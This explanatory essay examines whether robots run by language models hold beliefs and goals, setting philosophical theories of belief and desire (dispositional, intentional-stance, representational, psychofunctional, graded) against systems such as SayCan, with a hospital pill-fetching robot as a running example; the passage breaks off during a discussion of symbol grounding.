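# Would a robot run by a language model have beliefs and goals?

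## What would it mean for a robot run by a language model to believe or want something?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. In the early 2020s, engineers began using these programs to direct robots. The model receives a description of what the robot's sensors register, and its output determines what the robot does next. An embodied language-model agent is a robot, or a simulated body, whose decisions come at least partly from a language model.

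It is hard to talk about these machines without words like "knows" and "wants". In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a nurse's assistant robot and asks whether it knows that the pills are in the second drawer on the left. He argues that the answer matters in practice, because a robot that doesn't know will have to search instead of rolling straight to the drawer.

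Suppose a hospital robot must fetch a patient's pills from the second drawer of a cabinet at the far end of the ward. It can take a long corridor that is always clear or a shorter one that a trolley may be blocking. The robot can't see from its starting point whether the trolley is there. Does it believe that the pills are in the drawer, and does it want to deliver them? The answer depends on what happens inside the robot and on what believing and wanting require.

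### From predicting words to moving a robot

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As the AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), the model itself is only a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. After "Twinkle twinkle", the most likely next word is "little". To produce a sentence, a surrounding program has to repeatedly draw a token from those probabilities, add it to the text and run the model again. A chatbot adds another loop that alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies.

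A vision-language model takes images as well as text. It combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that converts pictures into numbers the language model can process, and is trained on pictures paired with text. It predicts how a text will continue given a picture. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that such a model may output "dog" because the picture contains a kennel. In a hospital, the model could output "pills" because of the label on a drawer, whether or not the drawer holds any.

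A language model runs a robot through a control loop that repeats for every decision and begins with the robot's sensors. In some systems, separate programs identify the objects in the camera images and describe them. For example, in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) had the language model request a snapshot of the scene and receive a structured description. In other systems, the model receives the images themselves. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model three camera views at every turn, along with the state of the robot's arms.

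Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and in most of these systems they stay the same while the robot works, so the system's record of this particular ward must be kept somewhere else. One place is the prompt, the text that enters the model at each decision. Zhang and colleagues kept all the earlier text in the prompt but only the images from the last two turns, so if an object is no longer in those images, the prompt includes its appearance only if the model wrote a note about it. Prompts also fill up. According to the Grid Robotics group's *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview of the field, a prompt of 128,000 tokens holds roughly three minutes of dense sensory memory.

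A system can instead put its observations in a separate store and search it when needed. Or it can maintain a map, often as a scene graph, which is a network of objects and places joined by relations such as "inside" and "next to". A stored location goes out of date without notice when a nurse moves the pills, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends storing when and how the robot made each observation along with its content. Lima and colleagues call such information "beliefs" and regard keeping it current as the core difficulty in getting a robot to follow a plan.

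The model then selects an action by naming a skill and its details, such as "navigate" and "pill cabinet". A controller carries out the action. Controllers adjust the motors about 50 to 1,000 times a second, while a large language model may need several seconds to tens of seconds for one decision, so in this kind of system the language model does not steer while the robot rolls down the corridor.

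Finally, the model receives the result as text, which may report success, failure, or a short diagnosis such as an unreachable position. Lima and colleagues call this message critical because without it the model may give a plausible but wrong explanation of why an action failed. Even a report of success needs checking, since a gripper can close as commanded and still miss the pill box. The text is added to the record and the loop starts again.

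### SayCan, a worked example

SayCan, a Google system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), is old now, but it has few parts and they are easy to inspect. It gave a one-armed kitchen robot a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", and used the language model PaLM to help choose among them. PaLM could not choose alone, because a language model can suggest things the robot can't do. Asked for help with a spilled drink, for example, it may well suggest using a vacuum cleaner when the kitchen doesn't have one.

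SayCan therefore scores every skill twice. The language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step towards carrying out the instruction. A second component, trained on the robot's successes and failures, takes the current camera image and estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from there. The system multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

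score of a skill = p(useful next step | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state)

Multiplication is the right operation if a skill that fails makes no progress at all, which is what Ahn and colleagues assume.

In an example with invented figures, the hospital robot is starting its errand. "Open the second drawer" scores 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for chance of success, because the robot is far from the cabinet, so the product is 0.03. "Go to the cabinet" scores 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for chance of success. Its product is higher, at 0.27, so the robot goes to the cabinet. SayCan then adds "go to the cabinet" to the text and scores all the skills again. Now that the robot is in front of the cabinet, opening the drawer has a good chance of success and scores highest. The process repeats until "done" scores highest.

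Ahn and colleagues tried the system on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, human raters judged that it chose a suitable series of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second component, the share of suitable plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. In a smaller trial with drawers, the robot planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only a third of them. So a robot that returns without the pills may have had the right information and the right aim, but failed because its arm was clumsy.

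SayCan's two scores correspond only loosely to a desire and a belief. The usefulness score resembles a desire because it depends on the instruction, but it also contains a good deal of general knowledge, for example that sponges are good for spills. The success score depends on the scene, as a belief would, but it covers only the present moment and doesn't record where an unseen object was ten minutes ago.

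SayCan also adds each chosen skill to its text whether or not it worked. If the drawer jams, the text still lists "open the second drawer" among the steps, and only the success scores can reflect the problem. Google's next system, Inner Monologue, passed descriptions of the scene and reports of success or failure back to the language model as text. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, its designers compared this to a person at a locked door who tries a key, finds that it does not fit and takes another.

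Many robot models of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, in which a network trained on robot data turns images and an instruction into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced one from Google DeepMind in November, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented the company's model for video understanding and tool calling in July. General-purpose models have also begun to control robots without a trained motor component. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose the target positions for a robot's arms itself, and its average success rate on 42 simulated tasks was 22.48%, higher than that of any of the 40 trained robot models on the public leaderboard. This approach is still slow. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second run by a simulated walking robot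 took 250 model calls averaging almost 40 seconds each, with the simulated physics paused during every call.

### What belief and desire do together

We would ordinarily explain the robot's trip to the second drawer by saying that it believes the pills are there and wants to deliver them. The explanation needs both the belief and the goal. If the robot believed the same thing but wanted to mop the floor, it would go past the cabinet, and if it wanted to deliver the pills but believed they were in the pharmacy, it would go to the pharmacy.

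Philosophers have used this joint role to write definitions. *AI Wellbeing* (Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a well-known one from Robert Stalnaker. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A disposition is a tendency to act or react in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry, and the robot can likewise be disposed to go to the second drawer while it stands at its charger.

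Because the definition of belief mentions desire, a single action is never enough to show what the robot believes or wants. If the robot takes the short corridor, it may represent a blockage as unlikely, or it may represent a blockage as quite likely but have a goal that gives great weight to the minutes it might save. To find out which, someone has to change the conditions, for instance by letting the robot hear that a trolley has just gone into the short corridor, or by telling it that the patient is in no hurry.

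In *Language Models as Agent Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2022) sets out the same idea in a form that suits machines. The world is in one of many possible states, and an agent's belief is its estimate of which one, for example a probability for each. Its desires are a ranking of the states that might come about. The agent forms an intention from its belief and desires, then acts on it. The action changes the world and yields new observations, which the agent uses to update its belief.

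Andreas adds a test for finding these states inside a system. A belief is a part of the system's internal state that has high mutual information with its past observations, so knowing one would let you guess a lot about the other. A desire is independent of the observations but has high mutual information with the actions. In the hospital robot, the entry "pills: second drawer" varies with what the camera has shown. The goal of delivering the pills doesn't, but it predicts where the robot goes. The instruction to deliver the pills also came from outside, through a microphone or a keyboard, so the test works only if "observations" covers what the robot finds out about its surroundings and excludes the orders it receives.

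In the functional sense used here, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does. Similarly, a heart valve is a valve because it lets blood through in only one direction, so a surgeon can replace the tissue with metal. A state of the robot counts as the belief that the pills are in the second drawer if it represents them as being there and guides the robot's actions accordingly. It should combine with the robot's goals, so that the same state sends the robot to the drawer when it must deliver the pills and leads it to answer "second drawer" when a nurse asks where they are. The robot should also drop the belief when it finds the drawer empty.

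A state can be a belief in the functional sense without feeling like anything. Schwitzgebel coined the term belief* for belief without any claim about consciousness. Philosophers disagree about whether the right pattern of behaviour is enough or whether the inside of the machine must be organised in a particular way, and the functional sense doesn't settle this. It also leaves open where in the robot the belief would be. The belief could be in the model's weights, the prompt or the map, or it could belong only to the whole system. Shanahan rejects the idea that it is in the weights, and he thinks that talk of belief becomes more fitting as a system gains the means to go and look for itself.

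Calling something a belief is easy. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, and no one takes the remark as a theory of phones. A more serious attribution, a claim that the robot really has beliefs and goals in the functional sense, should rest on properties that someone can test:

- Environment-tracking: when the robot observes that the pills have moved to another drawer, does its belief change, and in the right direction?
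- Stability: when nothing relevant has changed, do the belief and the goal survive a reworded question, the passage of time and a person who insists that the robot is wrong?
- Idiosyncrasy: does the robot have beliefs and goals that come from its own history on this ward, and that an identically trained robot on the next ward lacks?

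## Which theories would count such a robot as a believer?

A philosopher could deny that a robot believes anything even if it tracks its surroundings, stays consistent under pressure and has its own history. Depending on the theory, belief may also require a particular kind of inner state, conscious experience or features peculiar to human psychology.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Superficialism about a property is the view that readily observed facts settle whether something has that property. Schwitzgebel holds this view about belief, and he compares beliefs with personality traits. To be an extravert is just to act and react as extraverts typically do. Extraverts' brains produce these tendencies, but a creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

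On this view, believing that the pills are in the second drawer is just having the right dispositions. The believer tends to go to that drawer for the pills, name it when asked, conclude that opening the first drawer would waste time, and feel surprise if the second one is empty. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions the stereotype of the belief. Nobody can write out the full list, and every item on it has exceptions. For example, a nurse who believes that the pills are in the drawer may deny it to a thief.

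Schwitzgebel supports the view with an imaginary alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most of us would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but would not say so of a creature with our internal architecture and none of these tendencies. He also argues that we ask what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer, and that their architecture interests us only as far as it supports those things. In a 2016 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon his view on the day someone found the structure that a person has if she believes, say, that her daughter is at school.

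Because Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, he thinks that an entity with no experiences at all could be at best an in-between case, something that partly fits the stereotype and partly doesn't. Belief* needs only dispositions to behave, plus cognitive dispositions that can be spelled out in terms of behaviour. He gives five conditions for saying that a language model believes* a statement P:

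- When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or something to the same effect.
- It frequently outputs P when P is relevant to something else it is writing about.
- It rarely outputs a denial of P, a claim not to know whether P, or a denial of anything that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further statement Q, and Q matters to the text it is about to produce, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later.
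- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P comes in.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, and then listed the elements correctly with cobalt at 27. Because these answers conflict, it had no belief* on the matter. That model is now several generations old, so the example is more useful for illustrating the conditions than as evidence about current models. Even then, models were consistent enough on "Paris is the capital of France" that he thought they probably believed* it. He sets no exact threshold, but says that attributing a belief* has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, and a hospital's standard would be fairly strict.

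A robot's dispositions include movements as well as text. Suppose someone moves the pills while the robot is away. The robot tells a nurse that the pills are in the old drawer, and at pill time it rolls there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether someone has moved them, then searches or calls for help. Schwitzgebel would count this robot as a paradigm case of a believer* but at best an in-between case of a believer. He expects people to drop the asterisk before long. The word "belief" will then have changed its meaning, and asking whether such robots really believe will seem like a philosopher's quibble.

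Whether the robot counts as a believer therefore depends on consciousness only for someone who regards consciousness as part of belief. Schwitzgebel includes it because we want to know about people's inner lives as well as their conduct. If a person spoke and acted as though dungarees were hideous but felt delight when she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply in *AI Wellbeing* that most theories of belief have never required any experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

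There is a similar dispute about desire. On the hedonic theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a robot that feels nothing would want nothing, however persistently it worked to deliver the pills. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a person might be moved to do her duty without enjoying it, which seems a good reason to separate wanting from enjoying. In any case, the verdict on belief* is the one that matters for the functional sense of the words.

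Superficialism has been unpopular with philosophers who work closely with psychology. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that dispositions can't explain how beliefs cause behaviour. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, a disposition to go to the second drawer doesn't move anyone until something happens inside them, such as a stored representation becoming active. They also cite evidence that people sort cards much faster, and with fewer mistakes, when asked to make a pile of spades and clubs than when asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles are identical, so the difference must come from how people represent the task.

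Schwitzgebel answers that an explanation that uses "because" needn't refer to a hidden mechanism. For example, it is correct to say that a glass broke because it was fragile. This defends the ordinary use of "because", but an engineer whose robot keeps going to the wrong drawer will also want to know the mechanism. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying the mechanism, but he denies that belief consists in it.

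### Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

Another approach starts from prediction. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, which is how you know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act to satisfy those wants in light of those beliefs.

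Suppose a trolley was blocking the short corridor when the hospital robot passed it a minute ago. A nurse can predict that the robot will now take the long corridor without knowing anything about its weights or motors. She is following Dennett's main rule for beliefs, which is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, the robot might wrongly believe that the pills are in the second drawer because it correctly registered them there this morning.

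Dennett counts any system as a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. This may seem to make belief depend on the observer, since a clever enough being could predict the behaviour without the strategy. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. A Martian and a human both listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same but has to calculate every movement on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house.

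The Martian's method works, but it misses something objective, which Dennett calls a real pattern. Many different sets of movements would have brought the wine to the door, and the Martian doesn't see what they have in common. A list of the hospital robot's wheel movements on one occasion wouldn't reveal such a pattern either. The robot shows one if it reaches the second drawer by either corridor, steers around whatever chairs are in the way and tries again after a failed grasp.

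One worry is that the test is too easy to pass. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes it because the attribution doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know. But we naturally say that a chess computer doesn't take your knight because it knows it would lose its rook, and often we have no other practical way to predict its moves. Dennett accepts the chess computer as a believer, and even the thermostat, as a degenerate case.

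He then explains how a richer believer differs from a simple thermostat, which has a state that we might call the belief that the room is too cold. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different inputs and outputs, so its state has very little to do with heat in particular. If the thermostat also had a camera that recognised shivering people, could be told that it was cold, knew some geography and could shop around for fuel, each inner state would play a larger role and the device would work in fewer other places. With enough such additions, its states would fit rooms and their temperature so closely that it would be hard to interpret them as being about anything else. A hospital robot that can see drawers, listen to nurses and reason about locked cabinets is already much like this richer believer.

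In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) draws a similar line between language models and chess computers. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern one game and combine only with each other. A language model has belief-like states about almost everything that people can put into words, and it can combine them to reach new conclusions. This difference doesn't exclude the chess computer from being a believer, but it makes counting it as one less awkward. Calling it a very poor believer does little harm if we can say what it lacks.

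Unreliability is a stronger reason than the chess example to doubt that the robot has beliefs. Suppose it goes to the right drawer nine times and then heads for the pharmacy because a nurse has phrased the order differently. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) compare such failures to those of a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, perhaps because she has only memorised the answers. They agree that such failures can be evidence that a capacity is missing, but not when something else explains them equally well. Language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive tokens rather than letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People have odd lapses too, and many will say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although the story is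 about Noah.

Dennett accepts such breakdowns because no one is perfectly rational. Where the pattern fails, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what the person or machine believes. On his view, the robot is a believer to the extent that attributing beliefs and goals to it successfully predicts its behavior, which observers can check. They would still have to ask whether the pattern belongs to the robot or to a character that its language model is playing.

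### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists hold that to believe the pills are in the second drawer is to have an inner representation with that content which plays the right causal role. They therefore think someone could predict a robot's behaviour from outside even if it had no beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* quotes three conditions for states to count as beliefs and desires, set out in 1987 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the theory's best-known defender. The states must be open to semantic evaluation, as beliefs can be true or false. They must have causal powers. Common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must also be largely true of them, for instance that an agent who wants something tends to look where it believes the thing to be.

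Philosophers often picture a mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box". The representation "the pills are at the bedside" starts in the robot's desire box and, after a successful delivery, ends up in its belief box. The boxes stand for different ways a mind can use a representation, which is how an agent can believe, want or doubt the same thing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum warn against treating the boxes as literal places.

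Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some artificial agents already meet Fodor's conditions. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with the language model GPT-3.5. Each villager has a text file, called a memory stream, in which a program records what the villager observes. The model adds ratings of each memory's importance, general conclusions drawn from the memories and a plan for the day. One villager's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That villager invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plans.

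The sentences in the file are true or false, they affect what the villager does, and we can use them to explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. Fodor held that people think in an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that for these agents that language is English. The argument extends easily to a hospital robot with "pills: second drawer" in its memory and "deliver the pills" on its task list.

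But the words on a task list don't by themselves establish what the robot's goals are. A programmer could add code that turns every task into its opposite before storing it and turns it back when the robot retrieves it. The robot would then deliver the pills even though its list contained "do not deliver the pills", so anyone who took the list at face value would get the robot's goal backwards.

A defender of the argument can reply that the rest of the program fixes what the stored sentence means. Given the reversing code, "do not deliver the pills" functions as an instruction to deliver them, and someone who knows the code can translate it. That is correct, but it makes the English wording only a clue, and the real evidence is what the system does with the sentence. In an embodied language-model agent, the language model processes the stored sentence, and no programmer specified how it should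 respond. One line in a long prompt may have no effect, or the camera image may override it. A simple check is to change "second drawer" to "third drawer" in the memory and see where the robot goes. Evidence from the model's internal states can show whether the line contributed to the robot's choice.

Fodor's full theory, as Shevlin describes it, is stricter. It also requires thoughts to have parts that the thinker can recombine, so that anyone who can think that the trolley is blocking the bed can also think that the bed is blocking the trolley. An English sentence in a memory file has such parts, but Shevlin regards it as an open research question whether the language model processes the sentence part by part. So the robot meets Fodor's three conditions more easily than it meets the requirements of his full theory.

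Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists commit themselves to a cartoon sketch of the mind. One of his complaints concerns tacit belief. If the robot has stored "pills: second drawer", it seems odd to deny that it also believes the pills are not in the third drawer, in the pharmacy or on the roof. It seems equally odd to suppose that it has stored a separate sentence for each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that a person literally believes what she has stored and can infer the rest, and that inferring should generally take longer than retrieving. For the robot's memory file, at least, an engineer can easily check what is stored by opening the file.

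Schwitzgebel also complains that representationalists have trouble with in-between cases. Suppose the robot's map places the pills in the second drawer, while a later note in its memory places them in the third. The robot uses the map to navigate and the note to answer questions. Schwitzgebel could say that it sort of believes the pills are in the second drawer and sort of doesn't. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for separate stores of belief that may contradict each other, so they could say that the robot has two conflicting beliefs and uses them for different purposes. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Their description of the robot is more informative, because an engineer can use it to work out which record to correct.

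### Belief as human psychology describes it

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require more than a representation with causal powers. They defend a psychofunctional theory, on which the laws that cognitive science discovers about belief determine which representations are beliefs. They list several such regularities:

- People acquire beliefs automatically.
- Evidence against a belief puts them in an unpleasant state that they are motivated to escape.
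- They revise their beliefs in ways that relieve the discomfort.
- A belief grows stronger over time if left alone, and stronger still if the person keeps thinking about it.
- The more often a belief becomes active, the more accessible it is.

Much of this comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. In an experiment that Festinger and Carlsmith published in 1959, people turned knobs for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either one dollar or 20 dollars to tell others waiting to take part that the task was fun. Afterwards, those paid one dollar said they liked the task more than those paid 20 dollars did. The usual explanation is that 20 dollars was a good enough reason to lie but one dollar was not, so the people paid one dollar avoided thinking badly of themselves by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

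Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't discuss robots, but the consequences of their view are fairly clear. When the hospital robot finds the drawer empty, it can replace the old entry with a new one, and this process need not be unpleasant or push the robot to explain the empty drawer away. An entry in a text file also doesn't grow stronger overnight. Shevlin thinks it unlikely that language models would satisfy the list, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a psychofunctionalist may deny them beliefs.

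This theory wouldn't necessarily deny that the robot has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues mention evidence that language models reproduce some human cognitive biases. A robot that stuck to its first answer and explained away the empty drawer would fit parts of the list better than one that updated its records. It would also be a worse nurse's assistant, and it is strange that a robot could get closer to having beliefs by responding less well to the facts.

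Philosophers call this objection a charge of chauvinism, because the theory seems to treat peculiarities of our species as requirements for having a mind. Shevlin suggests that whether the charge succeeds depends on what the theory is meant to explain. Vertebrate and insect eyes detect light with different kinds of cell. An explanation of vertebrate vision has to include the vertebrate kind, but an explanation of animal vision in general has to leave the kind of cell open. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum may be right about human belief without having shown that nothing else could count as belief.

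The list also fits some human beliefs badly. Shevlin observes that we pick up and discard beliefs about where we left our glasses with little effect on the rest of our minds, whereas religious and political convictions carry a lot of emotion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves say that dissonance generally arises when something threatens a person's view of herself as good, smart or consistent. A nurse who finds the pills in a different drawer is unlikely to suffer much, so it would be unfair to demand distress from the robot in the same situation.

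### Belief as a matter of degree

To explain why the theories disagree, Shevlin divides everyday mental concepts into deep and shallow ones. A deep concept, such as mental imagery, applies only if the right kind of mechanism is at work. Some people report having no mental images but can still do tasks that others solve by rotating an object in the mind's eye. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. A shallow concept applies whenever the broader pattern is right, whatever produces it. The words "swim" and "fly" differ in a similar way. We don't normally say that a submarine swims, but we do say that an aeroplane flies.

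Shevlin thinks belief and desire are relatively shallow, while pain and nausea are deep. If so, a robot with an alien architecture might have beliefs and goals without any sensations. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise argue that our ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, though contrary evidence can defeat it. They also argue that claims about consciousness call for much more caution. Fodor would disagree that belief is shallow, and the way people ordinarily use the word "belief" can't show that he was wrong about the mind.

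Shevlin also proposes treating belief as a matter of degree. He draws on the Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced a close relative. The patient may be entirely convinced yet show no interest in who made the switch or why. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such states lie partway between belief and imagination. Shevlin takes this to mean that a state can be more or less belief-like on several dimensions, which might include how well it responds to evidence, how widely the agent uses it in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries.

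The robot's record of the pills might score high for evidence if it changes when the camera shows an empty drawer, and high for reasoning if the robot uses it to plan a route, answer a nurse and notice that it will need a key. The record would presumably score nothing for emotion. Its score for durability would depend on the robot's design. Shevlin notes that much of what a chatbot picks up from a user disappears with the conversation, but a robot can keep its observations in a permanent store. The chess computer's states respond well to moves on the board but are useless for anything else.

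This describes the robot better than a bare yes or no. But people sometimes need a yes or no, for instance when a hospital has to decide whether to write in an incident report that the robot knew the corridor was blocked. They could set a threshold for the purpose, as we do with "tall", but the answer would then depend on which dimensions they chose and how much weight they gave each one. Giving emotion a large weight moves the answer towards Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's verdict, and giving it none moves the answer towards Schwitzgebel's verdict on belief*. Shevlin concedes that we might not find anything scientifically interesting that human and machine beliefs share. Even so, his dimensions break one intractable question into several that experiments can address.

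The verdicts in the table are for a robot that usually finds the pills, keeps its records as text and has no conscious experience.

| Theory | What belief requires | Verdict on the robot | Observation that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficialism (belief) | Dispositions to act, reason and feel as a believer would | In-between case at best | Good evidence that the robot has the relevant conscious experiences |
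| Superficialism (belief*) | Dispositions to act and reason as a believer would, stable until new evidence comes in | Yes | It names one drawer and goes to another, or changes its answer when a nurse rewords the question |
| Intentional stance | Behaviour that an observer can predict, reliably and in many situations, by treating the robot as a rational agent | Yes | Predictions from its supposed beliefs and goals keep failing in new situations |
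| Representationalism | An inner representation of where the pills are, which affects behaviour as common sense expects | Yes, if the stored record guides the robot; less certain on Fodor's full theory | Editing the record makes no difference to where the robot goes |
| Psychofunctional theory | A representation that follows the regularities of human belief | Probably not | Its records strengthen with repetition, and it resists unwelcome evidence as people do |
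| Graded view | No single requirement; a position on several dimensions | Belief-like in some respects, with no emotional side | The record stops responding to evidence, or turns out to affect only one narrow task |

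## Does having a body make a difference?

None of the theories in the table requires a believer to have a body, and a chatbot could meet many of their conditions just by producing the right text. Shanahan gives the body a larger role, using the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person who isn't sure can walk over, look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this, where someone finds something out and then speaks and acts differently.

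### From a bare model to a robot

In his 2022 paper, Shanahan says a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. He then considers how far different systems built around a language model meet this condition.

Shanahan argues that a bare language model doesn't have beliefs. It may predict that "Burundi" will follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but he denies that this amounts to knowing where Burundi is. The model also predicts that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", and in that case there is no fact to know. But he accepts that the model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

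A chatbot's replies are a kind of behaviour, so we can explain them by describing the chatbot as having beliefs. For example, telling a colleague that it thinks you wrote a paper you have never heard of helps them make sense of its next few replies. But a chatbot that tells a nurse the pills are in the second drawer can't open the drawer to check.

Tools let a system check outside sources, such as the pharmacy's database, and correct its answer, but the database will also be wrong if someone moved the pills without recording it. Image input can show the system the drawer, but a model that only receives pictures depends on whoever takes them. A robot can open the drawer and, if it is empty, try the next one.

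Shanahan was cautious even about robots. SayCan's language model had learned from text alone, without talking to people while doing things with them, and the robot used language only to take instructions and describe its next steps. Newer robots can do much more, so the objection about their narrow range has weakened, but the one about how they learn language still largely applies.

In his 2024 clarification, Shanahan says that he took no metaphysical position in the 2022 paper, and he rejects some readers' view that he was denying that language models can have beliefs because they only predict words. When he writes that language models "do not literally have beliefs", he means that the word isn't always appropriate for them, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. The need for caution lessens gradually from the bare model to the robot, and he doesn't name a point at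 which belief begins. Someone who agrees with Fodor that beliefs are inner representations will therefore still want to know whether the robot has them.

A patient who can't leave her bed can't look into the pot either, yet she plainly has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein see no reason why even a human being whose whole life consists of text couldn't have beliefs. Shanahan could answer that the patient can check plenty of other things, and that she learned the word "pot" among people who used pots. This is a good answer, but it makes the ability to check things more important than having a body. A hospital computer with a camera in every drawer has no body in the usual sense, and it could keep track of the pills better than the robot.

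### What the robot's record is about

Dennett's example of a thermostat suggests another reason why sensors and movement matter. The same thermostat could control a water tank as easily as a room, and its state is about a particular boiler only because someone has wired it to that boiler.

A device with richer senses would react if someone connected it to something else. Dennett describes a two-way constraint between such a device and its surroundings. If you hold the device's inner state fixed, it will work properly in only a few surroundings. If you leave the state free and move the device, its senses will detect the difference and put it into a new state that suits the new surroundings. This close fit is what people mean when they say that a system contains a representation of its environment.

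Suppose the hospital robot's record were just the number 2, which made a motor open the second of four compartments. The same number in the same program could send a lift to the second floor, and nothing about it would concern pills. Now suppose the record were connected to a camera that can read the label on a pill box, a map of the ward, an arm that can feel whether a drawer has opened, and a microphone through which nurses can correct it. If someone swapped the cabinet for a linen cupboard, the robot would find towels and revise its record. It is hard to think of another job that a record with all these connections could do.

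A body can also connect a robot to its surroundings in very few ways. If the robot recognised the cabinet only by a barcode, someone could stick the barcode on the linen cupboard and the robot would still report that there were pills inside. A body helps to the extent that it gives the robot several ways to find out about the drawer and several uses for what it finds.

However richly a robot is connected to its surroundings, its record could fit more than one place. Dennett borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet exactly like Earth except for some difference that we can't detect. If you changed places with your double there, you wouldn't notice. Likewise, if someone moved the robot overnight to a perfect copy of the ward, its record would stay the same. Which drawer the record is about depends on the robot's actual place in the world. Dennett also finds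 no exact point between the thermostat and a system that really represents its surroundings at which representation begins, so on his argument representation is a matter of degree.

### Can text alone connect words to things?

The symbol-grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990, is how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, independently of how people interpret them. A model trained only on text learns how the word "drawer" relates to other words, such as "cabinet" and "handle". The objection based on this problem is that the model never connects the word to actual drawers.

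Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a well-known thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a brilliant octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to imitate one of them, although it has never seen anything on land. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think that the octopus couldn't connect the word "catapult" to the actual object.

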